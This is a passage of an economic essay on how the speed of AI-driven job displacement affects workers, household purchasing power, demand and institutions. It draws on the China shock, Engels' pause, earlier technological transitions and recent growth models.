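A third reason speed matters is that workers are also customers. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) describes a spiral in which firms replace staff with AI, the staff spend less, other firms' sales fall, and those firms automate more to protect their profits. New work for people counteracts this spiral. If it appears quickly enough, labour's share of income holds steady. If it appears somewhat more slowly, that share falls and settles at a lower level. If AI improves and spreads too fast for new work to keep up, the spiral continues until the government steps in.

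AI may reduce consumer spending more than the number of lost jobs would suggest. Chen cites estimates that the best-paid fifth of Americans account for 47% to 65% of consumer spending, and many of them do the office work that AI is most likely to take over. Lenders have also issued mortgages assuming that these people will keep their salaries. If the change were slow, banks could revise that assumption for new loans, but a fast change would affect people who had already borrowed.

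Chen calls this a stress test, not a forecast, and the exact point at which the spiral takes over is not reliable. The stability condition in the main text's proof implies that faster displacement makes the economy more stable, but Chen concludes the opposite from it. The mechanism is plausible, but its strength depends on how soon new jobs appear and how quickly governments replace lost income, and Chen's model can't determine either.

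Governments may struggle to tell how bad the damage is while they can still limit it. Chen expects firms to stop hiring before they lay people off, and unemployment claims don't count people who were never hired. Payroll figures can instead overstate the damage, because new work often starts with founders and contractors who aren't on any payroll. Esposito and Zhang calculate that if such work takes one to three years on average to appear in the statistics, a true fall of 0.23% in paid hours would look like a fall of 0.6% to 1%.

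## What do earlier economic transitions show about speed?

Large numbers of people have left old kinds of work before, at very different speeds. These episodes show what real workers did, whereas models rely on assumptions about what workers would do. But the episodes can't isolate the effect of speed as a model can, because they also differed in who lost work, where those people lived and what other jobs they could get.

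### Leaving the farm

In 1900, about two in five American workers worked on farms, and by 2000 about one in fifty did. Because the whole workforce grew nearly fivefold, the number of farm workers fell by only about three quarters, or an average of 1.4% a year. If a working life lasts 45 years, a little over 2% of workers retire each year. Farm work could have shrunk at that average pace without anyone changing trades, if about one young person took up farming for every three farm workers who retired.

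The decline of farming is the standard example of a slow transition because farmers' children could go into other work, such as typing, without losing a job or having to unlearn a trade. But it wasn't slow in the decades after the Second World War, when farm employment fell faster than retirement alone could have reduced it, so many people had to leave farming in the middle of their careers.

Workers could leave their old jobs more easily when the new work was similar. The economist Rodrigo Adão says in Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Will Benefit from AI?* that a farm labourer could learn factory work in "a few weeks or months".

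When an occupation shrinks quickly, retirement absorbs much less of the decline. If an occupation stopped hiring, about two thirds of its workers would retire within thirty years, but only a ninth would retire within five years. If the jobs disappeared in five years, nearly all the remaining workers would have to find new work in mid-career.

### The China shock

The best-studied fast case is the rise in American imports from China after 2000. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's share of the American market for manufactured goods rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007, then levelled off. Many economists had expected this to do little lasting damage in any one place. They thought that if a furniture factory closed in North Carolina, its workers would move to other industries or states, and the loss would spread thinly across the country.

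Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, tested this by comparing local labour markets that had specialised in different industries. Their follow-up, *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021), divides the continental United States into 722 areas within which people commute. Each area's exposure is the sum, over all manufacturing industries, of

industry's share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports as a share of the US market for its goods.

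Suppose a tenth of a town's jobs are in furniture, and furniture imports from China grow by an amount equal to 30% of the American furniture market. Furniture then adds three percentage points to the town's exposure.

Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which might help American factories too. To separate this from China's growing ability to export, the three economists used Chinese sales to eight other rich countries to predict each area's exposure to Chinese imports. If sales of the same Chinese products were also rising in Germany, Japan and Australia, American demand was probably not the cause.

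The 2013 study found that exposure raised unemployment, lowered labour force participation and reduced wages. By a conservative estimate, exposure explained a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

The follow-up, which covered the years to 2019, estimated that Chinese competition had lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, 55% of the total fall. Other local employers replaced few of these jobs, so 86% of the loss carried through to the overall employment rate. The only groups that left exposed areas in noticeable numbers were immigrants and American-born people aged 25 to 39. Government benefits replaced very little of the lost income.

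These effects were still there nine years after the import surge levelled off. The collapse of coal mining had similarly lasting effects. Employment in coal regions was still low more than 25 years after the decline began in 1980.

Cheaper Chinese imports did not make up for the losses everywhere. *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that 6.3% of Americans had lower real incomes even after accounting for the lower prices.

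AEI's *you autor know* objects that people have widely misunderstood this research and that the effects it found are small. The research certainly has one important limit, which is that comparing areas shows how much worse the exposed ones did than the others, but not how trade with China affected all of them together. The 55% figure therefore assumes that employment was unaffected where exposure was zero.

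The China shock was also not very fast nationally. If the entire 1.54-point loss had come within ten years, it would have averaged about 0.15 points a year, roughly an eighth of the peak rate of job loss on the *slow* path in Levy Yeyati's simulation. The shock did so much harm because the losses fell heavily on particular towns.

Autor and colleagues found worse outcomes in areas that had few graduates or depended on a narrow set of industries. They also cite research that found Japan's export boom of 1975 to 1985 had no effect on local employment rates in the United States. The areas most exposed to the earlier East Asian export booms were richer and better educated. So change at the same speed can do very different amounts of harm, and a national rate of job loss may be a poor guide to conditions in the worst-hit places.

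### Places recovered before people did

In *Places versus people*, Autor and colleagues linked census, tax and employment records to follow individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. The table shows how an area with one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports differed from an otherwise similar area. Job changes are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000.

| | 2000 to 2010 | 2000 to 2019 |
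|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019, the exposed areas had gained more jobs than the others. Their employment rate was still lower because their population had grown even more, though the 2019 estimate is imprecise and the true gap could be zero.

Most of the new jobs went to young adults entering the labour market and to immigrants taking their first American job. The jobs were mainly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and the growing industries generally paid less than manufacturing. Judged only by the number of jobs in 2019, these places had adjusted, but the new jobs mostly hadn't gone to the people who had lost factory work.

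The study also followed people who worked in manufacturing in 2000. In 2010, their employment rate was about one percentage point lower for each standard deviation of exposure. By 2019, the gap had shrunk to about a third of a point. More of them had moved into other local work, but they were less likely than similar workers elsewhere to have taken a job in another area. Low- and middle-paid workers were also less likely to have moved up into the best-paid third. For the middle group, this was true even of many who stayed in manufacturing.

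The recovery in their employment rate is less encouraging than it looks because the study drops people when they turn 65. The 2019 figure therefore covers only those who were 45 or younger in 2000. A machinist who was 50 in 2000, lost his job in 2004 and never worked again is counted in the 2010 figure but not the 2019 one.

Still, Autor and colleagues conclude that the exposed workers mostly stayed in the labour market, though they did not fully recover their lost earnings. Lasting harm may therefore more often mean lower pay than the permanent exit in Levy Yeyati's model, at least for younger workers.

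Research on mass layoffs supports the same conclusion, whatever caused the layoffs. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving workers who left struggling firms earned about 25% less a year in the long run than they otherwise would have. Many of these workers had new jobs, but their skills, seniority and contacts had been worth more to their old employer than to anyone else.

These losses are larger when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter estimated in 2011 that American men who were let go in a mass layoff lost 1.4 years' worth of their former earnings over the rest of their careers if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%.

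Faster automation could also do more harm than slower automation even if both displace the same number of people and all of them eventually find work again. If the fast path pushes unemployment above 8% while the slow one keeps it below 6%, each displaced worker might lose twice as much. But this comparison comes from recessions, when employers cut hiring nearly everywhere. Automation could raise unemployment while some industries are still short of staff, and the loss might then be smaller.

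### Engels' pause

A long transition can also be hard on workers. In his 1845 book on the English working class, Friedrich Engels described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) finds that the economic data broadly support him. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (what a wage could buy) rose by only 12%. If wages had kept up with output, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840 than they were.

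| Period | Growth in output per worker (a year) | Growth in real wages (a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Ricardo published his revised view of machinery in 1821, in the middle of the period when wages didn't grow. Workers eventually caught up. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. But someone who started work in 1780 would have seen little of that gain, because 1840 was sixty years away, longer than most working lives.

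Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new inventions made factories and machines more valuable, and there weren't enough of them, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%. Capital's share of national income rose from a fifth to more than two fifths, while labour's fell from about 60% to around half. Owners invested part of their profits. By the middle of the century, they had built enough capital to use the new technology fully, and wages began to rise along with output.

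Others blame poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars, which made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports and kept food expensive until 1846. Another explanation is that surplus farm workers kept moving to the towns and holding wages down. Allen rejects this because only 36% of the British workforce was still in farming in 1801, too few to have that effect.

Some historians doubt that the pause happened. Gregory Clark calculates that wages rose faster, and output more slowly, than in the series Allen uses. On his figures, workers gained more from the industrial revolution than capitalists did. Allen doesn't think Clark's series improve on the standard ones, but the size of the pause depends heavily on which series is right.

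If Allen is right, more time to retrain would not have solved the workers' problem. A weaver's son could have spent ten years learning a new trade and still earned little more than his father, because so much of the growth went to profits. The adaptation inequality covers whether people can change jobs before the old ones disappear, but not what the new jobs will pay.

AI could produce a similar pause, since it needs huge investments in chips and data centres, but there is less reason to expect wages to rise afterwards. In Allen's account, wages rose once capital was plentiful because more machines needed more people to work with them. If AI can also do those people's work, building more of it might not raise wages.

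### Does the new work need new skills?

Transitions also differ in who can take the new jobs. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared the spread of electricity and assembly lines in American manufacturing after 1900 with the spread of computers and the internet after 1980. They used census data on men aged 16 to 64. They measured each occupation's exposure to the new technology by how many of its workers were in industries that used it heavily, then checked whether more exposed occupations grew faster over the next forty years.

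| | Manufacturing, from 1900 | Computers, from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| When employment responded | Within 20 years | Only after 2000 |
| Extra growth over about 40 years (one standard deviation more exposure) | About 21% | About 13% |
| Relative pay | Changed little | Jumped in the 1980s, later faded |
| Response of workers under 30, compared with older ones | 21% larger | 124% larger |

(The text of the paper gives the extra growth as 0.2% and 0.1%, but these appear to be changes in logarithms, which work out to the larger figures above.)

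In the occupations exposed to computers, pay jumped at least ten years before employment grew. Employers wanted more of these workers straight away, but few people could do the work. If computers had simply spread slowly, pay and employment would both have risen slowly.

Adão and colleagues think the reason is that computer-intensive jobs involved very different tasks from most others. They scored each occupation on how much manual, routine and cognitive work it involved, and compared the scores. Occupations that used computers heavily scored unusually far from the rest of the economy, while the manufacturing occupations of 1900 did not. A craftsman could learn to run a new machine, but he couldn't easily become a programmer. The growth of computer-intensive work therefore depended on young people who had trained for it.

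The evidence for this is good but indirect. The study has no detailed information on tasks in 1900, so it assumes that the occupations that were most manual or most cognitive in later data were also the most manual or most cognitive in 1900. It also compares age groups rather than following individuals. Everyone in the older group in 2019 was 25 or younger in 1980, so the forty-year result provides little evidence about people who were already mid-career when computers arrived.

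In one model, slow adjustment makes a new technology less valuable, because most of the benefits go to people who start work after it arrives. Making it much easier for older workers to switch cuts this loss by about a third.

Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar describe two ways the adjustment to AI could go in a summary of their research. If people can use AI with skills they already have, as may be true of chatbots, the adjustment could be fast, like the one in manufacturing. If the new work needs rare skills, it could be slow and depend on new workers, like the adjustment to computers. Chicago Booth reports that they think it is too early to say which will happen.

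The speed of automation matters far more if only people who trained for the new work from the start can do it. A bookkeeper who can learn the work in a few months might cope even on a five-year path, as long as there are enough new jobs. If she can't learn it, the jobs have to be filled by newly trained people as they enter the workforce. About a ninth of the workforce would be new after five years and two thirds after thirty, so only the slower path would give most of the workforce time to turn over.

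AI may also make it harder for young people to move into growing kinds of work. After 2000, manufacturing in the exposed areas shrank mainly because fewer young men without degrees went into it, and new entrants took the growing service jobs instead. If employers in many fields respond to AI by cutting junior jobs, as some already seem to have done, young people will have fewer places to learn the new work.

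### How far does the comparison go?

The China shock hit some regions hard while others kept hiring. AI could affect the same occupations in every region at once, in which case a displaced accountant would gain little by moving. Most displaced factory workers didn't move, though, so this difference may matter less than it seems.

Money from outside may have mattered more. Autor and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that federal pensions and health insurance for retired people paid for many of the new health-care jobs in exposed areas. Taxpayers elsewhere could support those areas because their incomes were holding up. If AI displaced workers across the country, the government would have to raise the money by taxing a smaller total of wages or by taxing the profits from AI.

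The shock also stopped growing after about 2010, and it never reached most local services. A furniture worker who retrained as a nursing assistant in 2005 did not have to worry that Chinese imports would take that job too. AI could keep spreading into new kinds of work, including some that displaced workers had just trained for.

Past machines did not help design their successors. A power loom could replace weavers, but human engineers had to design each better loom. AI already does part of the research that produces new AI systems. If this speeds up progress enough, AI could become much better at the work someone is training for before she finishes a two-year course.

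## Is a short or a long transition to a low-cost economy safer?

People who lose their pay to AI could still end up better off if AI also makes the things they buy cheap. But an employer can stop paying them within a month, while their rent may take decades to fall, if it falls at all. The harm a transition does depends largely on what people live on in the meantime.

### Which prices would fall?

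Prices should fall first for services that AI can deliver entirely over the internet, such as translation, software, tax advice and tutoring. Serving one more customer takes little except computing power, and Chen estimates that the cost of running AI falls by about 30% a year.

AI agents could also compare every offer on the market, which would hurt firms that profit when customers don't shop around. Chen attributes 60% to 80% of margins in travel booking to such frictions, but only 30% to 50% in legal services and financial advice, where licences also keep competitors out. Margins are only part of a price, so prices would fall by a smaller percentage than margins. Customers might save nothing if a firm with few rivals kept its prices up and took the difference as profit.

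Physical goods will probably take longer to become cheap, because someone has to build the robots and supply the materials and energy. Some physical work might never be cheap to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task can't be automated, people will keep working however much computing power the economy has.

Robots might halve the cost of building a flat, but in the centre of a big city much of the price is for the land, and AI can't make more of it. If other things became cheap, people might even bid more for that land.

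Some work may also stay expensive because people want a human to do it, or because the law requires one. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects growth, does not yet include rules that reserve work for lawyers or judges, though it lists them among the bottlenecks that might be added. The economist Pascual Restrepo suspects that the preference for humans is weaker than it seems. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Even where the preference is strong, the price depends on what else the workers could earn. If AI pushed millions of people into hairdressing, haircuts would get cheaper, which would help customers who still have an income but hurt hairdressers.

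A household's cost of living depends on the price of everything it normally buys. If AI made free the things that account for a tenth of its spending, its cost of living would fall by only 10%. If 35% of its spending went on rent and other things that didn't fall in price, everything else would have to become about 62% cheaper for its cost of living to fall by 40%.

### How soon could most things be cheap?

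The argument for abundance is that computing power can grow much faster than the number of workers. Restrepo defines "bottleneck" work as work that must expand if the economy is to keep growing, and suggests food and energy production as examples. Once AI can do all of it, given enough computing power, output grows as fast as computing power does. If AI does the scientific research too,

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β),

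where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β were 2, computing power that grew by 20% a year would make output grow by about 30% a year.

The argument against is that production depends on its scarcest part. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose AI provides unlimited free output of tasks that make up a share s of the economy. In their production function, total output is then multiplied by

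(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

With σ at 0.5, making software free would raise output by 2%, as software is about 2% of the American economy. Making half of the economy's output free would double the total, and making nine tenths free would multiply it by ten. So most of the gain comes near the end, when few weak links are left. But with σ at 0.2, making half of the economy's output free would add only 19%. Charles Jones gives the same figure for AI that replaces all cognitive labour, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of his article.

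Past growth suggests that weak links do limit the economic effects of automation. Conversable Economist repeats Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. If AI continues past patterns of automation, Jones and Tonetti expect growth to reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry did, they expect growth to explode, but not until around 2060. Their paper is preliminary, and they estimated which tasks machines took over in each period by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

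Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than the work it criticizes allows for. It says the fastest scenario in that work has growth of 13% a year by 2040, but expects at least 30% itself. Output doubles in 28 years at 2.5% annual growth, in under six at 13%, and in less than three at 30%. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the wider dispute largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

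People can lose their jobs to AI quickly even when the economy grows slowly. A copywriter can be replaced by AI that does only a small share of the economy's work, while her rent and groceries cost as much as before. Bottlenecks delay the fall in those prices but don't protect her pay. They raise pay for people whose work is still scarce, and Restrepo expects some of them to earn large temporary premiums, but the copywriter benefits only if she can do that work.

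### The gap between income and prices

A household's purchasing power, as a share of what it was, is

income as a share of old income / price of the usual basket as a share of its old price.

The figures in the following examples are illustrative, not forecasts. A household loses half its income over two years, while the price of its usual basket of goods falls by only 10%. Its purchasing power falls to 50/90, or about 56%, of the old level. If its income then stays the same, its purchasing power recovers to 50/60, or about 83%, once the basket is 40% cheaper than it was at the start.

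The table compares three transitions to a low-cost economy. In each, income and prices fall steadily between the dates given. The last column is the extra money, in years of old income, that the household would need to keep buying everything it used to buy.

| | Lowest purchasing power | After ten years | Extra money needed over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income halves in 2 years, basket is 40% cheaper only after 10 | 56% | 83% | 2.4 years of income |
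| Income halves in 2 years, basket is 40% cheaper after 4 | 56% | 83% | 1.5 years |
| Income halves and basket becomes 40% cheaper together, over 10 years | 83% | 83% | 0.5 years |

If income and prices fall together over ten years, the household avoids the deep trough but still ends up 17% poorer, and it stays that way unless it gets transfers or income from capital. Faster price cuts help a household that has already lost its pay, but in this example keeping its pay for longer would help more.

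The comparison changes if prices eventually fall further than income. Suppose income halves in two years while the basket gets 10% cheaper, as before, but by the end of year five the basket is 80% cheaper than at the start. The household regains its old standard of living late in year four, and by the end of year five it can buy two and a half times as much as at the start. Savings or a loan worth about nine months of its old income would cover the shortfall. If the same changes took thirty years, the household's purchasing power would never fall, but it would take about 27 years to double.

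A short transition is attractive if conditions are better after it than before. If they are worse, a faster transition only brings the loss sooner, and borrowing can't cover a permanent shortfall as it could a temporary one.

Debt makes the gap wider, because mortgage payments don't fall when other prices do. Suppose a household spent 30% of its old income on a fixed mortgage and then lost half its income. It would have 20% of its old income left for everything else, which used to take 70%. Even if everything else became 40% cheaper, the household could buy less than half as much as before. Chen calculates that a permanent 20% loss of income would raise a borrower's chance of defaulting in a given year from about 2% to 18%. Most homeowners would be safer than this borrower, whose debt payments take two thirds of income at the start.

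### When workers stop spending

Chen's spiral, in which firms that replace staff deprive each other of customers, could make the trough deeper for everyone. It starts when income moves from workers, who Chen assumes spend 85 cents of each extra dollar, to owners of capital, who he assumes spend only 15. If a tenth of national income moves from wages to profits, consumer spending falls by 7% of national income.

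Firms might see this coming and still not stop. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why with a model of competing firms. In their example, AI does a $100 job for $30, so a firm saves $70 by replacing the worker. The worker recovers 30% of her lost pay elsewhere, which leaves her with $70 less income. She used to spend half her income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales.

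If there are ten such firms, the one that replaced her bears only $3.50 of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest. It therefore acts as if it gains $66.50 from automating, although the industry as a whole gains only $35. With very many firms, the industry automates twice as much as would maximize its profits. If AI cost $70 instead, replacing her would save $30 and cost the industry $35 in sales, yet each firm would still gain by doing it.

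In this model, a basic income makes people better off but doesn't change any firm's decision, and neither does a tax on profits. A tax on each automated job would change the decision if the tax equalled the loss that falls on rivals, which is $31.50 in the ten-firm case. A benefit paid specifically to displaced workers should also help, because it counts as replaced income in the model and so reduces the lost sales.

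In Chen's model, whether the shortfall becomes a crisis depends mainly on how fast AI improves and how fast new work for people appears. Chen ran the model 2,000 times with varying assumptions. In the median run, new work absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%. The 14% depends on the ranges Chen chose for these assumptions, so it isn't the probability of a crisis.

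Chen's main simulations also assume very fast adoption, with AI going from 10% to 90% of its final level of use in a little over two years. American firms' adoption so far suggests this will take more than nine years. At the assumed speed, AI that improves by 20% a year cuts consumer spending by 5% to 12% over a decade, compared with 5% in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

There are several reasons to expect a smaller shortfall than Chen's main results:

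- **Investment.** Owners who don't spend their profits can build factories and data centres, which also pays people. Nothing in Chen's model makes investment rise when consumption falls. Chen also acknowledges that owners probably spend 30 to 40 cents of an extra dollar rather than 15. At 35 cents, consumer spending would fall by 5% of national income instead of 7%, and investment would have less to make up. Firms may be reluctant to build new capacity while their customers are getting poorer, however.
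- **Falling prices.** If goods get cheaper as fast as wages fall, people can buy as much as before. Chen accepts this objection, but thinks falling prices will help less if firms keep the savings as profit, if households mostly buy things like housing and health care, or if they have large debts.
- **Monetary policy.** Central banks can cut interest rates within weeks, which supports lending and makes some debts easier to pay. It doesn't give anyone back her wages, so Chen calls it necessary but insufficient.
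- **Transfers.** Governments can replace lost spending directly. In the simulation with 20% annual improvement, transfers worth a tenth of output that arrive within six months keep labour's share of income above 40%, down from 56% at the start. Chen estimates that new transfer programmes usually take one to three years.

With these offsets, a severe slump seems unlikely unless adoption is much faster than it has been and governments respond late. But stable total demand would not protect every household, because total sales could hold up if former office workers bought less food while owners of capital bought more yachts and data centres.

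### Who owns the machines?

Restrepo's model shows why a rich economy might do little for people who live on wages. Once AI can do all essential work, output is roughly

A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all human workers),

where A is what one unit of computing power can produce. Employers pay people according to how much computing power their work saves. Suppose human work is worth 100 units and the machines also supply 100. Workers then get half of all income. If the machines grow to 900 units, output rises fivefold, but pay buys exactly what it did before, and the workers' share is down to a tenth.

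Lower prices help people who live on wages only if their pay falls by less than prices do. If both fall by 40%, they can buy no more than before. In Restrepo's model, the long-run gains from cheaper production go to whoever owns the computing power.

More hopefully, Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, also finds that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up their own economy without AI and earn what they used to. Some workers could still lose badly, since this applies only to the total. The result also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs, but workers who set up on their own would need land, and the AI economy would be bidding for it too. Restrepo argues that wages and land rents combined would still rise, but tenants could be worse off because they pay rent rather than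 receive it.

Economists expect rapid progress to concentrate wealth further, so most households couldn't count on owning much of the new capital. In the illustrative example, the household needs an extra 40% of its old income to buy its old basket at the end of year two, but only 10% once the basket is 40% cheaper. To earn that extra income from savings at a 4% return, it would need ten times its old annual income in the first case and two and a half times in the second.

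People therefore need transfers most early on, when AI has done the least to make the country richer and governments may have trouble raising the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that if AI replaces British office workers, income tax receipts shrink along with their wages. Britain could then afford to support them only as far as it taxed the profits from automation. In the simulation, if new work roughly keeps pace with displacement, unemployment peaks during the transition and then settles at 10% to 20%. If no new work appears, it rises towards half the workforce.

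Restrepo suggests sharing the gains either by redistributing them as a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. Chen proposes a public fund that owns part of the AI infrastructure and pays dividends to households. Such a fund pays little until it has built up, so a government relying on it in a short transition would have to start it well before people lost their jobs. A tax-funded payment can start sooner, but a later government can cut it.

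### What people lose besides pay

Transfers could replace every dollar of lost pay and still leave people worse off. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review by Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), collects evidence on people without jobs. In Denmark, people who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a 79% higher risk of death in that year, and their risk was still 11% higher twenty years later. These are large increases in a small risk, since few people of working age die in any one year, but they occurred in a country with one of the stronger welfare states.

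Jobs also give people status, a timetable and a sense of common purpose. In studies of Swedish and American lottery winners, 85% to 89% kept working, even in an American study where the average prize was $7.2 million. Instead of quitting, Swedish winners often worked shorter hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave.

Yet most retired people are satisfied with their lives. Much of the difference seems to come from choice. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that they were forced to stop working, and they report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to stop. Social expectations matter too. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and went from being unemployed to being retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed.

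This evidence doesn't clearly favour a short or a long transition. A British study found that unemployment hurts people less when others around them are unemployed too, so there might be less shame in losing a job when millions lose theirs together. But the increase in deaths after job loss is larger where unemployment is high. A long transition lets more people leave work by retiring when they want to, but it could also leave a minority out of work for decades in a society that still judges people by their jobs.

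People can get some of what work provides in other ways. Among older adults, volunteering for an hour or two a week is associated with better health and more purpose, though healthier people may also be more likely to volunteer. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave young Americans public jobs during the Depression, lengthened participants' lives by about a year. Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income alone would not be enough, but they left out trials of basic income, so their conclusion is based on what happened to other groups.

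The Gulf states also show the risk of depending on a single provider. Their citizens had secure, well-paid government jobs and were generally happy with them. After oil prices collapsed in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies and often repressed the protests that followed. People who depended on payments from a few AI companies, or from a government that taxed those companies, could be in a similar position.

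### The case for each

The best argument for a short transition is that during a long one, people will die of diseases that faster progress might have cured in time. Conversable Economist reports Jones's suggestion that gains in health could matter more than economic growth, perhaps giving people now alive several decades of extra healthy life. But medical research could speed up without insurers automating their claims departments any sooner, so this is an argument for fast science more than for fast job displacement.

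A sudden loss might also force politicians to act. The US Congress passed a large rescue package within weeks of the first pandemic lockdowns in 2020. The China shock was slower and more scattered, and the people it hurt got little government help. On the steady ten-year path in the example, purchasing power falls by only about 2% in the first two years, which is unlikely to cause protests, though the household ends up 17% poorer. A slow transition can also hold down living standards for longer than a person's career, as Engels' pause did in Britain.

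However, a crisis may not produce the right help. Congress could treat the pandemic as temporary, but households that lose their pay to AI may need permanent support. In a long transition, a government that uses the time can try out a new tax on AI profits, find out how companies avoid it, and fix it before losing most of its income-tax revenue. More people can also use the time to retire or retrain.

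A long transition isn't always smooth. In Restrepo's model, if AI can already do the work but computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay. Thirty years of occasional breakthroughs could therefore be rougher than ten years of steadily adding chips. Faster progress may bring other dangers, though. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because an attacker has to break only one link.

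A longer transition looks safer for people who live on wages, unless a government has arranged in advance to replace their lost income. A short one could still leave them much better off if prices fell far enough. But after two years, a household with half its old income and prices down by 10% cannot tell whether its basket of goods will eventually be 80% cheaper or only 40% cheaper, and neither can anyone who might lend to it.

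## Which institutions would fall behind if progress accelerated?

Like households, legislatures, regulators and courts could run out of time to adapt. Faster AI research would give them more to deal with, but most of them would still work at their usual pace.

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that everything people invented and discovered between 1925 and 2025 had instead arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, believed that the US would have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within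 24 hours.

The danger in faster progress comes from what doesn't speed up with it. If everything in history sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But people would still think and argue at the old pace, and institutions would keep their schedules. For example, American regulators met to consider Pfizer's covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice of the meeting.

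### Could AI do a century's research in ten years?

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of thinking AI can do grows about 25-fold a year, because models become ten times as efficient and companies have 2.5 times as much computing power to run them. They think AI will probably match the combined effort of all human researchers within two decades, and possibly well within one.

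More effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and find the easy ideas first. The paper uses a standard growth model that includes both effects:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4),

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. To make technology improve ten times as fast, the world would need about 21.5 times as much research effort. To keep up that pace for ten years while ideas got harder to find, effort would have to grow by a further 40% a year. In total, effort would rise about 620-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI's research effort rises ten-millionfold in the decade after it matches that of people.

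However, much research also needs experiments, and a drug trial can't finish before patients have had time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science could still advance quickly, and that scientists with abundant AI help would design much better experiments. To allow for physical limits, they raise their estimate of the effort required to about 10,000 times today's level. Their conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of 1,000.

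This comfortable margin depends on the model. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a different one, in which AI researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. In that model, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear". If effort climbed steadily to that level over ten years, progress would average only about seven times its present rate, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. But a parliament would hardly find it easier to keep up with 70 years of progress in a decade than with 100. It matters more whether AI can take over most research. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up by 1.3 to 3 times, which is a long way from that and applies only to AI research.

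### Which problems can wait?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a decade to raise many hard problems at once, including new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship, AI systems that escape human control, the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space. Some people who expect superintelligent AI think the only problem that really matters is alignment, or making AI do what people intend, because people could then ask the AI to solve the rest.

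Forethought's paper gives three reasons why waiting for AI to help won't always work. First, some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. Second, some opportunities will close early. For instance, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead in AI, but the eventual leader would have little reason to sign. Third, what people do now affects when good AI advice arrives and who can use it. If procurement rules keep advanced AI out of a ministry, the ministry can't use superintelligent advice even when a nearby company can.

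A problem can wait if help will arrive before the harm does, if the best solutions will still be available, and if the people responsible will have access to that help. Nobody needs to decide soon how to divide the resources of another star system, but countries may need to agree early that none of them will seize those resources.

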